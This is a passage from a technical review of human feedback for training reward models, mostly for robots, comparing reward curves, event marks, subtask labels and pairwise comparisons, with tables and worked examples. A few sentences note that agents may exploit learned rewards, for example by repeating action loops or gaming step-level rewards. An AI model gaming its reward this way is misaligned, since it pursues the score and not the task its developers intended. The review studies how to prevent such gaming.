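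This adds the comparison between episodes that DeepMind's ranking loss lacked. The team tested the model on robots and scenes absent from its training data, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Correlation with time within successful episodes | Kendall's tau between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
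| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed episodes added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A model can thus track progress almost perfectly within good episodes and still distinguish poorly between good and bad episodes. Human sketches of failures might also help, since they show where progress was lost, but Liang and colleagues consider such labels too expensive to collect at this scale.

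Elapsed time is a crude substitute for human judgement because it increases even when the robot is fumbling. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore has people mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly, then uses a fixed rule to turn the marks into a progress curve. If a robot has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw it was inserting, its progress falls to 6/9. Because the rule puts every annotator on the same scale, a reward model can safely be fitted to the curves by regression.

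They retrained Robometer on human reward curves and compared it with the same model trained on its original time-based targets, so only the targets differed. They measured how often a well-executed moment scored higher than a badly executed moment of the same subtask in another episode. With the human curves, this share rose from 64 to 84 per cent for assembling a model aeroplane and from 76 to 87 per cent for a model car. Each task had only 12 badly executed moments, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both tasks improved.

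### Whether a closer fit gives a better robot

Engineers would like to choose between reward models without running a robot for each one. Rahtz and colleagues found that their models' error on held-out sketches was a poor predictor of how well the agent would do. The sketches didn't cover all the situations the agent got into, and small errors near the bonus threshold had large effects. They ended up choosing the training settings by running the agent in the real environment, which would be unsafe if the environment were dangerous.

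Cao and colleagues are more optimistic. Among the four reward models they compared, those with lower error on 50 unseen tasks had equal or higher robot success on both tasks tested. But that is only four models, and one of the tasks had only 12 trials per robot. Their robots also learned from changes in predicted progress, without a bonus that depended on a sharp threshold.

Konyushkova and colleagues found that learning from recorded data can work even with an imperfect reward model, although measures of fit still helped them choose one. The remaining errors matter most where the robot can exploit them. A team should therefore test its reward model on episodes from the newest version of the robot, especially those with the highest predicted reward. In an hour, one person can sketch reward curves for a few dozen of these episodes and check whether the robot's behavior justifies the predictions.

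## Marking events and intervals instead of drawing curves

Annotators can usually tell when an episode gets better or worse, but they disagree about how high to draw the reward curve. Several groups have therefore stopped asking for curves. Their annotators place event marks (a positive or negative label at one moment) or interval labels (a category, such as "failed", for a stretch of the episode), and a formula or a learned model converts the labels into numbers. This takes less time and needs no shared scale, but the value of each event then depends on the formula, which often assigns the same value to very different events.

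### One spike per episode

A year after the robot experiments, another DeepMind team tried reward sketching on simulated agents and gave it up. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), one player in a virtual playroom types an instruction or a question, and a second player, the solver, carries it out or answers. The team built a sketching tool like the one Cabi and colleagues used, with the same green zone for success. Annotators took a long time to draw graded curves, and the team struggled to keep the curves consistent across annotators and types of instruction. The variety of tasks probably made this harder than it had been for the robots. It is easier to decide how high to draw the curve for a half-built stack than for a solver who is halfway to answering a question about the colour of a chair.

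The team therefore asked annotators only to judge whether the solver had succeeded and, if so, to draw a small spike into the green zone at the moment of success. It also shortened the recordings to at most 60 seconds, because longer ones required more concentration and a steadier hand.

For episodes with human solvers, 92 per cent of individual labels matched the majority label for the episode, or 88 per cent if successes and failures count equally. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each annotator's own label helps to form the majority. Three people guessing at random would match their majority 75 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), a later paper from the same programme, used a separate set of reference episodes. Annotators placed one marker at the first success or the first failure, and their balanced accuracy was close to 90 per cent.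 That figure covers only whether they chose success or failure. According to the paper, they sometimes put the marker at the wrong time, so the accuracy of the timing is less certain.

### Five million marks

A single spike doesn't record how the solver reached that point, which matters more in longer episodes. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), annotators watched five-minute episodes and marked as many moments as they liked. They scrubbed through the recording, as in reward sketching, so reaction lag should have been small. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, they marked picking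 up the duck and entering the bedroom as positive, and picking up something else or going into another room as negative.

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator, and the average was 1.2. This let the team cover more varied behaviour but left less evidence of how far annotators agree.

Abramson and colleagues considered ordinary pairwise comparisons between episodes, but every episode had its own room, conversation and tasks. This made it hard to judge, for example, whether an agent that built a crooked tower did better than one that miscounted the chairs. They therefore decided to compare moments within a single episode.

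### How inter-temporal Bradley-Terry works

The method, called inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, trains a model to estimate a utility U for each moment. This number measures how well the episode has gone so far, based on all the images and dialogue up to that moment. Training uses pairs of moments from the same episode, an earlier one with utility U₁ and a later one with utility U₂, along with the marks between them.

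| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| only positive | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) | raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| only negative | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) | lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| none | C(U₂ − U₁)² | pulls the two utilities together |
| both kinds | no loss | none |

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the top row is the usual Bradley-Terry formula with the later moment as the winner. C sets how strongly the model should keep the utility flat where nobody placed a mark.

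Suppose a robot grasps a block at step 60 and drops it at step 120. The annotator places a positive mark at the grasp and a negative mark at the drop.

- Steps 50 and 70 have only the positive mark between them. If the model gives them utilities of 1 and 2, the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 2 and 1, the loss is 1.31.
- Steps 70 and 110 have no mark between them, so training pulls their utilities together.
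- Steps 110 and 130 have only the negative mark between them, so the utility should fall.
- Steps 50 and 130 have both marks between them. The marks don't reveal whether grasping and dropping a block is better or worse than never touching it, so training skips the pair.

The result is roughly a staircase that goes up at positive marks and down at negative ones. It tolerates small timing errors. If the annotator places a positive mark at step 65 instead of 60, a pair of steps such as 62 and 70 wrongly counts as an improvement, but the pair 50 and 70 still correctly counts as one.

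Annotators don't specify how much the utility should change at each event. The loss on a positive pair keeps shrinking as the gap between the two utilities grows, so the gap is limited mainly by disagreement in the marks and the pull towards flatness. In a simplified case without that pull, if people mark a certain kind of event positive 90 per cent of the time and negative the rest, the loss is smallest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If they mark it positive 60 per cent of the time, the best gap is 0.41. The gap therefore depends on how reliably people approve of an event rather than how much the event matters. Picking up the right duck may earn as much as putting it on the shelf, because hardly anyone would mark either as a mistake. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every mark as equally important.

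The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Without discounting, this removes the reward for hovering near the goal, as it did for progress, but the agent might still gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. The utility depends on the whole history of the episode, so it might not return to its earlier value when the agent picks up a duck and puts it down again.

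Abramson and colleagues worry that their agents may be short-sighted. If annotators often mark an action as a regression, the agent may avoid it even when the task requires it, such as taking a crooked tower apart to rebuild it. The discount factor of 0.96 per step makes the agent more short-sighted. If the agent acted 15 times a second, as the 2020 agents did, a reward one second away counted for 54 per cent of its value, and a reward five seconds away for only 5 per cent. Annotators placed a mark about every 21 seconds on average. The agent could probably cope with such long gaps only because it had already learned to imitate human players.

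### Results, and why predicting the marks did worse

Training on the learned reward improved the imitation agent. In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89 per cent of its interactions successful, which was 93 per cent of the rate for human players. Its success rate roughly doubled in an automatically scored test of putting one object next to another. After two rounds of marking and retraining on building towers, with 55,000 episodes in the first round and 66,000 in the second, the agent scored higher than humans. It improved less at answering questions than at moving things.

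The team also trained a model to predict, at each time step, whether a person would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and used its sampled predictions directly as rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The resulting agent beat pure imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on utilities.

The rarity of marks is probably part of the reason. At 30 frames per second, five minutes of video has 9,000 frames and about 14 marks, so the model is nearly always right if it predicts no mark. The model also has to predict exactly which frame gets the mark, though that choice is largely arbitrary. In the utility method, each mark affects every pair of moments with one before it and one after it, as long as no opposite mark lies between them, so the exact frame matters little. The direct rewards also don't cancel, so an agent that repeatedly picks up the duck may collect 1 each time, unless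 the model also predicts a negative mark for putting it down.

None of these experiments included an agent trained on graded curves or on comparisons between episodes. They show that marks can train a capable agent, given hundreds of thousands of episodes, but not that the discarded curve heights were useless.

### Subtask boundaries and quality intervals

Cao and colleagues did compare types of annotation directly, for robots that assemble models over several minutes. The annotators for Grana mark where subtasks end and which stretches went badly. They also record whether each subtask succeeded and label each bad stretch as suboptimal or regressed. A stretch is suboptimal if the robot is clumsy but loses no progress, such as when it holds a screw at the wrong angle, and regressed if it loses progress, such as when it drops the screw. Unlabeled stretches count as normal.

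Twelve annotators tried this and three alternatives on 100 trajectories. Two reviewers then checked together whether each annotation followed the instructions.

| What annotators provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| quality intervals only | 90% | 1.4 |
| subtask boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |
| boundaries and quality intervals | 90% | 1.5 |

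Scoring a four-minute assembly takes about ten minutes, while labelling it takes about six. The saving is convincing because the difference is large compared with the spread between annotations (standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4 minutes per minute of video).

The acceptance rate is easier to misread because it measures whether an annotation followed the protocol, not whether two annotators agreed. Two annotators could both follow the protocol and still disagree about whether a grip was suboptimal. Each method also had its own protocol, and the rules for numerical scores may be easier to break. The annotators each produced one annotation per trajectory, so the study may already have the data to calculate an agreement coefficient. The study also tested numerical scoring, and drawing a curve freehand with a mouse might be faster or slower.

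### How the labels become a curve

Grana's curve gives each of a task's K subtasks equal weight. The curve's height is therefore (k + p)/K, where k is the number of completed subtasks and p is the progress on the current one, from 0 to 1. A few rules determine p from the labels.

1. A regression sets p to zero and keeps it there until the robot starts to recover.
2. Within an uninterrupted attempt, p rises 20 times as fast during normal stretches as during suboptimal ones.
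3. If the attempt ends with the subtask, p reaches 1 for a success and stays at 0 for a failure.
4. If a regression interrupts the attempt, p first climbs to a cap, or to a fraction of the cap if the attempt was short.

For inserting a screw, the cap is 0.95 and an attempt takes nine seconds to reach it. Cao and colleagues chose these values after comparing successful demonstrations with more than 20 trials in which they deliberately caused failures.

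The dropped screw from the previous section illustrates the rules. With six of the model aeroplane's nine subtasks complete, the robot works normally on inserting the screw for 8.33 seconds, then drops it. Just before the drop, p is 0.95 × 8.33/9, or 0.88, so the curve is at 6.88/9, or 0.76. The drop lowers the curve to 6/9, or 0.67. It stays there for the next 19 seconds, while the robot picks up the drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and returns to the screw. The robot then picks up the screw and inserts it in about ten seconds, and the curve rises to 7/9, or 0.78.

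The 20-to-1 ratio makes the progress curve almost flat during suboptimal stretches. In a successful attempt with four normal seconds and four suboptimal ones, the normal seconds account for 95 per cent of the progress.

### What robots learned from these curves

Cao and colleagues trained robots with Grana's predictions in two ways. On two short tasks, they used reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, with predicted changes in progress as the reward. On the two long assembly tasks, they trained the robot to imitate recorded actions, weighting each action 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how much progress Grana predicted it had made.

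| Task | Trials per robot | Successes with Grana | Successes with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a star | 20 | 13 | 10 (best other reward model) |
| Moving tubes to a rack | 12 | 8 | 5 (best other reward model) |
| Model aeroplane, first round | 12 | 7 | 5 (no weights) |
| Model car, first round | 12 | 7 | 5 (no weights) |
| Model aeroplane, second round | 12 | 9 | 6 (no weights) |
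| Model car, second round | 12 | 8 | 5 (no weights) |

Each row differs by only two or three successes, so no single row is persuasive. But the weighted robots did better in every row, and across the four assembly comparisons they succeeded 31 times out of 48, while the unweighted ones succeeded 21 times. Weighting by predicted progress probably helps. A separate test on a toy tractor had a much larger difference, with nine completed assemblies out of ten instead of two. In that test, Grana chose between imagined futures while the robot worked, and the other robot did no such planning, so much of the gain may come from planning itself.

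These experiments vary the reward model or the weighting, not the type of annotation. The closest test of the annotation is the retraining of Robometer on constructed curves, described in the previous section, which made the model better at distinguishing good execution from bad. Cao and colleagues also checked how often the model's score fell after an annotated failure and rose again on recovery. Retraining raised this share from 60 to 70 per cent for the aeroplane and from 49 to 85 per cent for the car. However, the check is lenient because it takes the lowest score in the three seconds after the failure, at about one score per second, so random scores would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The model trained on time-based targets therefore did no better than chance on this check, and the retrained model was clearly better only for the car.

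### How badly reward models rank setbacks

Other work from 2026 confirms that reward models are weakest on setbacks. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people gave progress values at a few chosen moments, about 13 per recording and 375,172 in all. Zero marks the start of the episode and values can be negative, so an attempt that knocks the beaker off the table can score below one that never begins. A reward sketch from 0 to 1 cannot represent that difference. People still choose the values themselves, so annotators may use the scale differently.

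Zhai and colleagues then tested how well reward models rank the changes between neighbouring annotated moments. Their measure, average precision, is high when the changes a model ranks as the largest drops are real drops. The best of the other models scored 22 per cent on drops and Robometer scored 11 per cent, while every model scored above 91 per cent on rises.

The high scores on rises mean little, because a model that ranks changes at random scores about the share of changes that are rises. The weakest models cluster closely around 90 per cent, so that share was probably about the same. By the same reasoning, a random ranking would score roughly 10 per cent on drops, and several of the reward models did barely better than that. Zhai and colleagues' own model reached 39 per cent, but it still ranked many setbacks wrongly despite training on annotations made under the same rules as the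 test.

The team used this model to select parts of recordings instead of to reward the robot. It kept stretches in which the robot made progress or recovered from an error, and removed idle stretches and those that led to failures. Robots in this experiment also learned from human corrections, and with the same number of corrections, adding the selected stretches made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. To select stretches, a model only needs to get the direction of change right, so errors in the curve's height matter less.

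Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, dropped numbers from the annotation. Their model, trained on human labels, classifies each half-second step as normal, suboptimal or failure. Annotators label with hindsight, so later frames can reveal that an earlier step was a mistake, but the step still counts as a mistake if a recovery follows. On 40 held-out episodes, the model found 53 per cent of the failure steps. None of the general-purpose models tested found more than 12 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra found none.

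The model also labelled about 11 per cent of the normal steps as failures. Because there were far more normal steps (3,942) than failures (300), it produced more than 400 false failure labels and only about 160 correct ones, so at least seven in ten of its failure labels were wrong. Using these labels as penalties would often penalise a robot for normal steps.

For one test, Leng and colleagues turned the labels into a progress curve by adding up weights of 1 for normal steps, 0.5 for suboptimal steps and 0 for failures, then scaling the curve to end at the episode's predicted outcome. If a successful episode has 30 normal steps, 6 suboptimal ones and 4 failures, the weights add up to 33, and each normal step raises progress by 1/33. A dropped screw only pauses progress on this curve, while on Grana's it erases the progress made in the current attempt. The two groups use almost the same categories,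 so the difference comes from the rule for converting labels into progress. Leng and colleagues' rule suits their test, which checks how closely progress follows elapsed time in successful episodes, but it would be a poor reward for teaching a robot not to drop things.

### Using events only to order moments

The annotators for *Event2Reward* identify events such as a stall, a loss of progress or a recovery, and link each event to moments before and after it. Training then requires only that the model order these moments correctly. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the model's score p while the cup is down should be lower than both the score before the drop, p_a, and the score after the recovery, p_r. The loss is

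$$\max\{0,\; p - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\}^2$$

where m is a fixed margin. If p_a is 0.50, p_r is 0.45 and m is 0.1, any score above 0.35 for the dropped cup incurs a loss. A score of 0.55 would cost 0.04.

The paper reports 87.56 per cent agreement on the main category of event in 8,146 trajectories. This figure compares labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that also processes images, with labels from people who had not seen the model's, so it doesn't measure how often two people agree. It also isn't corrected for chance and doesn't cover whether the model and the person placed the event at the same time. Still, it suggests that a model could do much of the initial labelling, with people resolving the disagreements, as they did in this project.

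Training on order alone was not enough. When the team continued training on only these relations, the model satisfied 59 per cent of them, more than any other version, but its scores within an episode varied by only 0.002 on average, which gives a robot almost no reward to learn from. When the team also trained on elapsed time in successful episodes, the scores stayed spread over about half the scale and the model still satisfied 54 per cent of the relations.

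Robots learned much better from this combination. On four simulated tasks, their success rate averaged 37 per cent over the course of training, compared with 20 per cent with elapsed time alone and 19 per cent with elapsed time and preferences between whole episodes. On three real insertion tasks, robots reached 60 per cent success after 30 minutes of training, compared with 38 per cent for Robometer and 23 per cent for a reward given only at success. These averages come from three training runs per task with 20 test episodes each, so they are better supported than Grana's. Labelling the events in five clumsy recordings took about one minute per task. But the reward model had already trained on thousands of hours of video and a large set of labelled events, so a team without such a model couldn't expect the same result from a minute of labelling.

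### What the rules leave out

A consistent rule can still make the same error every time. Grana's curve gives each subtask the same share, so placing a wing counts as much as inserting a screw, even if the screw is much harder. It also treats completed subtasks as permanently complete. If the robot knocks the wing off while working on the screw, the curve still counts the wing as placed.

Local progress within each attempt also depends on elapsed time. The attempt that ended with a dropped screw had reached a local progress of 0.88 after 8.33 seconds, whereas a flawless attempt that took 20 seconds would have reached only 0.42 at the same point. The failed attempt would therefore score about twice as high as the successful one just before the failure. An annotator drawing a curve with hindsight would more likely lower it where the grip began to slip.

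Unmarked stretches are ambiguous too, as they were with the radio listeners who pressed only one of their two buttons. Grana treats an unmarked stretch as normal work and lets progress rise at full speed, while inter-temporal Bradley-Terry treats it as no change. If an annotator overlooks ten seconds of fumbling, Grana's curve will keep rising at full speed through them.

Categories also hide differences of degree. Annotators may label both a slightly crooked fold and a badly crumpled one "suboptimal", and that label gives a reward model no basis for scoring the crooked one higher. Categories may therefore be too coarse for tasks where quality is the main goal.

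A large advantage of rules is that a team can change them later. If it decides that dropping a screw should be penalised more, it can recompute every curve from the same labels, whereas annotators would have to redraw their sketches. People could also help set the heights without drawing anything. Booth and colleagues corrected the flat stretches of a curve by asking people which stretches looked more alike. A team could ask similar questions about the points between subtasks, of which the aeroplane has only eight, and use the answers in place of equal shares.

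## Dense curves against sparse comparisons

A reward curve contains more information than a pairwise comparison, but people make fewer mistakes when they compare. None of the experiments below had one group draw curves and another compare episodes for the same amount of time, so the choice between the two methods depends on indirect evidence about how much information each provides, how many errors people make and how long annotation takes.

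### How much information each provides

A comparison provides at most one bit of information. A reward curve for a 200-step episode ranks 200 moments, which have 200! possible orders. In principle, the curve could therefore provide log₂(200!), or about 1,245 bits, the most that 1,245 comparisons could provide.

The real figure is far lower because neighbouring ratings nearly repeat each other. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, the 200 ratings are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, which can be ordered in 10! ways and so provide about 22 bits. With an autocorrelation of 0.98, they are equivalent to about two, and ordering two ratings provides one bit, the same as a comparison.

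Even 22 bits is too high an estimate for a progress curve, because it assumes that every order is equally likely. If each of the nine changes between the ten ratings has a 90 per cent chance of being a rise, the curve provides only about 4 bits on average. Each rise provides 0.15 bits and each drop 3.3, so drops provide most of the information on average. These figures leave out timing. If a curve has a single drop and the annotator places it on the right step out of 200, the timing alone provides 7.6 bits, or 4.3 if the annotator is accurate only to within a ten-step window.

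Comparisons also provide less than their maximum of one bit each, because annotators make mistakes. An answer provides at most 0.53 bits if annotators pick the worse episode 10 per cent of the time, and at most 0.28 bits if they do so 20 per cent of the time.

However, dense curves and comparisons provide different information. If one annotator's curve for an episode ends at 0.9 and another annotator's curve for a second episode ends at 0.7, the curves rank the two episodes only if both annotators use the same scale. A comparison ranks the episodes without any scale, but doesn't show when the worse one went wrong.

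*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the number of comparisons needed to learn a score for each item depends partly on how well the comparisons link the items and on how far apart the compared items are (the margin). If no comparison links two groups of items, all the scores in one group could be too high, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

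If a team ignores the absolute heights of its reward curves, each curve compares every moment of an episode with every other moment in that episode but with nothing in other episodes, so 60 curves form 60 separate groups. The reward model connects some of these groups because it has to give similar rewards to frames that look alike, and most episodes of a task start with similar frames. This helps less with a failure that looks unlike anything in the other episodes. A comparison between two episodes links them directly.

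### Whether people compare better than they score

An engineer can turn scores into comparisons by dropping the numbers and keeping the order, for example when someone estimates one person's age at 40 and another's at 35. Since no processing can add information to data, it may seem that scores must be at least as good as comparisons.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants. Some participants, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, and the others picked the item with the larger number in each pair. The team then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each method gave the wrong order.

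| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors in the order of the scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
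| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

(Search results and taglines have no correct order, so those figures show how often participants disagreed with each other.)

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that the argument for scores works only if scores and comparisons have the same kind of random error, which they evidently don't. People don't seem to compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. For example, someone may know that Paris is further from Moscow than from London without any idea of the distances in kilometres.

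Comparing saves less time than it appears to. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) lists the number of responses in six of these experiments. These counts imply that each item appeared in only one pair, so participants who compared items gave half as many answers as those who rated them individually. Per answer, comparing two ages took about 6 seconds and estimating one took 7, while comparing two taglines took 50 seconds and scoring one took 34. Comparing was much faster per answer only for distances and spelling. Scoring ten items also puts all 45 possible pairs in some order, whereas five comparisons cover only five pairs.

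These results matter for any team that collects curves and then trains on their order, as Cabi and colleagues and Ji and Chen did. Using only the order can't make the data as accurate as direct comparisons would have been. Sketches may lose less accuracy than typed numbers, because the annotator can scrub back to an earlier frame before deciding how high to draw the current one. A team could check this by showing annotators pairs of frames from episodes they have already sketched, asking which frame is closer to success, and counting how often the answers contradict the sketch.

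### How much less noise comparisons need

A comparison has less error but also less detail, so Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower error is enough to compensate. They assumed that a score is the item's true quality plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ_c. For comparisons, they used a model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which people compare the two true qualities with noise of standard deviation σ_o. Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or pairs. With the best method of estimation, the mean squared error per item in the worst case is

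$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here κ is Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where B is the furthest an item's quality can be from the average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors shrink at the same rate as people give more answers, so collecting more data doesn't favour either method, and the noise determines which is better.

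The theorem is less helpful for finding the point where comparisons become better. Since κ can't exceed 0.25, the upper limit for comparisons is at least 80dσ_o²/n. Comparisons are therefore certain to be better only if the standard deviation of the noise in scores is at least about nine times that in comparisons. Scores are certain to be better only if theirs is at most about a seventieth of that in comparisons, and almost all real tasks fall between these limits.

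The formula shows a less obvious weakness of comparisons. When σ_o is very small, κ is close to zero and the upper limit becomes very large. Comparisons, like event marks, reveal the size of a difference only when people answer inconsistently. If everyone prefers a finished stack to a dropped block, their answers don't show whether the stack is slightly better or a hundred times better.

Shah and colleagues also fitted both models to their experimental data, and comparisons gave better estimates where they had low enough noise. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. A robotics team can do this with episodes in which sensors recorded when the robot grasped or dropped the block.

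### What scores on different scales still show

Annotators' scores can be more informative than their order alone, even if each annotator uses an unknown and incompatible scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves this, contrary to what many researchers believe. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the scales, and each person's scale can stretch and shift the true values in any way that preserves their order.

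In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two people each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither person has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule reliably beats guessing, not even always choosing the item with the higher score. But they give a randomized rule that always does. If the scores differ by x, it chooses the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w(x))/2, where w can be any function that rises from 0 towards 1, such as x/(1 + x).

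Suppose a lenient annotator would give a good episode 0.9 and a bad one 0.8, while a strict annotator would give them 0.3 and 0.1.

- If the lenient annotator gets the good episode, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is 0.8, and the rule chooses correctly with probability 0.72.
- If the lenient annotator gets the bad episode, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3. The higher score is now wrong, but the difference is only 0.5, so the rule still chooses correctly with probability 0.33.

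The average is 0.53, slightly better than a coin toss. The rule works because the better episode raises the score any rater gives, so the difference in scores tends to be larger when it favors that episode.

This shows that heights from different annotators carry some useful information, but a gain of 3 percentage points is small compared with what clear instructions or a green zone for success could achieve. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, because people who spend little time on each answer may give scores that contradict their own ranking. Their examples of suitable tasks are peer review and laboratory tests. Spending a minute on a sketch is probably closer to these than rating live.

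### The argument for ratings

Comparisons also don't record how much better the preferred episode was. Suppose robot A folds slightly more neatly than robot B in nine episodes out of ten, but breaks a cup in the tenth. A wins nine of the ten comparisons. But if A scores 0.82 nine times and 0 once, and B always scores 0.80, A's average is 0.74, so B is better on average. A reward model trained on the comparisons could learn that breaking a cup is worse than folding untidily, but it would need more comparisons to learn how many untidy folds are as bad as one broken cup.

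Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that a comparison can't show that both episodes were bad. They prefer to have people rate each whole episode, using labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". With three equally common labels, a rating provides up to 1.58 bits for watching one episode, whereas a comparison provides at most one bit for watching two. They also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less mentally demanding than comparisons.

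R4 takes one episode from each rating category and adds up the model's predicted rewards for each episode. It then ranks the totals with a smooth version of sorting, which lets training adjust the model gradually, and penalizes the squared difference between each episode's rank and its rating. Suppose three episodes have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The loss uses only the order of the categories, so training can set any gap between the total predicted rewards of "neutral" and "good" episodes.

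R4 matched or beat methods based on ratings and comparisons when a program supplied the feedback. In the study with human participants, it beat an older method that also used ratings, so the study doesn't show whether people teach better with ratings than with comparisons. R4's theoretical guarantees assume that nobody puts an episode in the wrong category. A rating for the whole episode has the same credit assignment problem as a comparison.

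### What agents learned from each kind of label

The comparison method became standard after Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and took about three to five seconds per pair to choose one. Around 700 such choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a simple behaviour such as walking.

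Christiano and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label, using exact labels that a program calculated from the true reward. On simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. The researchers suggest that the robots' rewards varied so much in size that scores were hard to predict. The scores contained no human error, so the advantage of comparisons came from the training problem, and more accurate human scoring would not necessarily remove it.

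"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. A short clip narrows down which actions deserve credit, so clip comparisons assign credit more precisely than comparisons of whole episodes but less precisely than a reward curve. However, people need some time to understand what is happening in a clip, so very short clips waste annotation time.

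In a broader test, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), by Yannick Metz and colleagues, simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. It found that types other than comparisons could also produce good reward models. But the simulated feedback took no human time to give, so these results don't show which type is the best use of a person's time.

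The same is true of Konyushkova and colleagues' simulated labels, where one episode labelled step by step was as useful as roughly six to twelve labelled only as successes. If checking the last frame for success takes a person five seconds, step labels would be the better choice only when they took less than about 30 to 60 seconds per episode. A reward sketch takes about that long and gives more detail than solved or unsolved, but the experiment didn't test whether the extra detail helps.

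Human comparisons can produce a dense reward if people answer more specific questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watched two whole episodes and compared them on several qualities they could name themselves, such as speed, carefulness or the formality of a table setting. The reward model scores the episode so far on a named quality at every moment, and is trained so that the sum of these scores matches people's choices. The model learned to track progress on long tasks although nobody marked subtasks. Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, the robots succeeded 38 percentage points more often than with rewards for success alone or with ordinary comparisons.

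That is a large improvement, but several things changed at once. People gave several answers about each pair of episodes instead of one, and the robot learned from a separate score for each quality. The experiment still shows that a model can learn a curve without people drawing one. Comparisons may also be an easier way to collect judgements of several qualities than having people track two or three at once with a dial.

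Mundnich and colleagues used comparisons to build a curve for a single recording. They took the green-screen videos described earlier and asked online workers which of two moments was more similar in colour to a third. An algorithm then placed all the moments on a line so that the distances between them agreed with as many answers as possible. The resulting curve matched the true signal except for its overall level and spread. The study is one of the few with both human labels and a known correct curve.

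Comparisons are hard to use for a whole video because they require so many questions. At one moment per second, the longer video has 267 moments, and putting them in order takes at least 1,770 error-free answers. At three seconds per answer, this would take about an hour and a half, while ten people can track the whole video with a slider in a combined 45 minutes. Booth and colleagues' correction needs far fewer questions because it uses them only for the flat stretches. Ten flat stretches have 360 possible triplets, which people could answer in 18 minutes at that pace.

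Research on language models that solve mathematics problems has compared step labels with outcome labels on a much larger scale. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that both led to similar numbers of correct answers to school problems, but that step labels reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers. But the step labels cost far more, because people had to provide them, while a program could check final answers almost for free. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) mainly on outcomes that a program could check. It reported that step-level reward models had not worked well because steps were hard to define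 and judge, and the model could exploit the rewards. For answers that no program can check, comparisons of whole responses remained the usual method in 2026, according to Pukdee and colleagues, although Kharyal and colleagues also mention recent work with graded labels. If a sensor can confirm that a robot succeeded, robot training resembles the mathematics case, and human labels are most valuable for judging how the robot got there.

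### Ranking episodes from unfamiliar robots

Robometer's ranking test, described earlier, provides the most detailed recent evidence on progress labels versus sparse comparisons. Cao and colleagues also ran the test on Grana. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the test's six collections of episodes.

| Model | Training | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | progress only | 0.292 |
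| Robometer | progress and comparisons | 0.507 |
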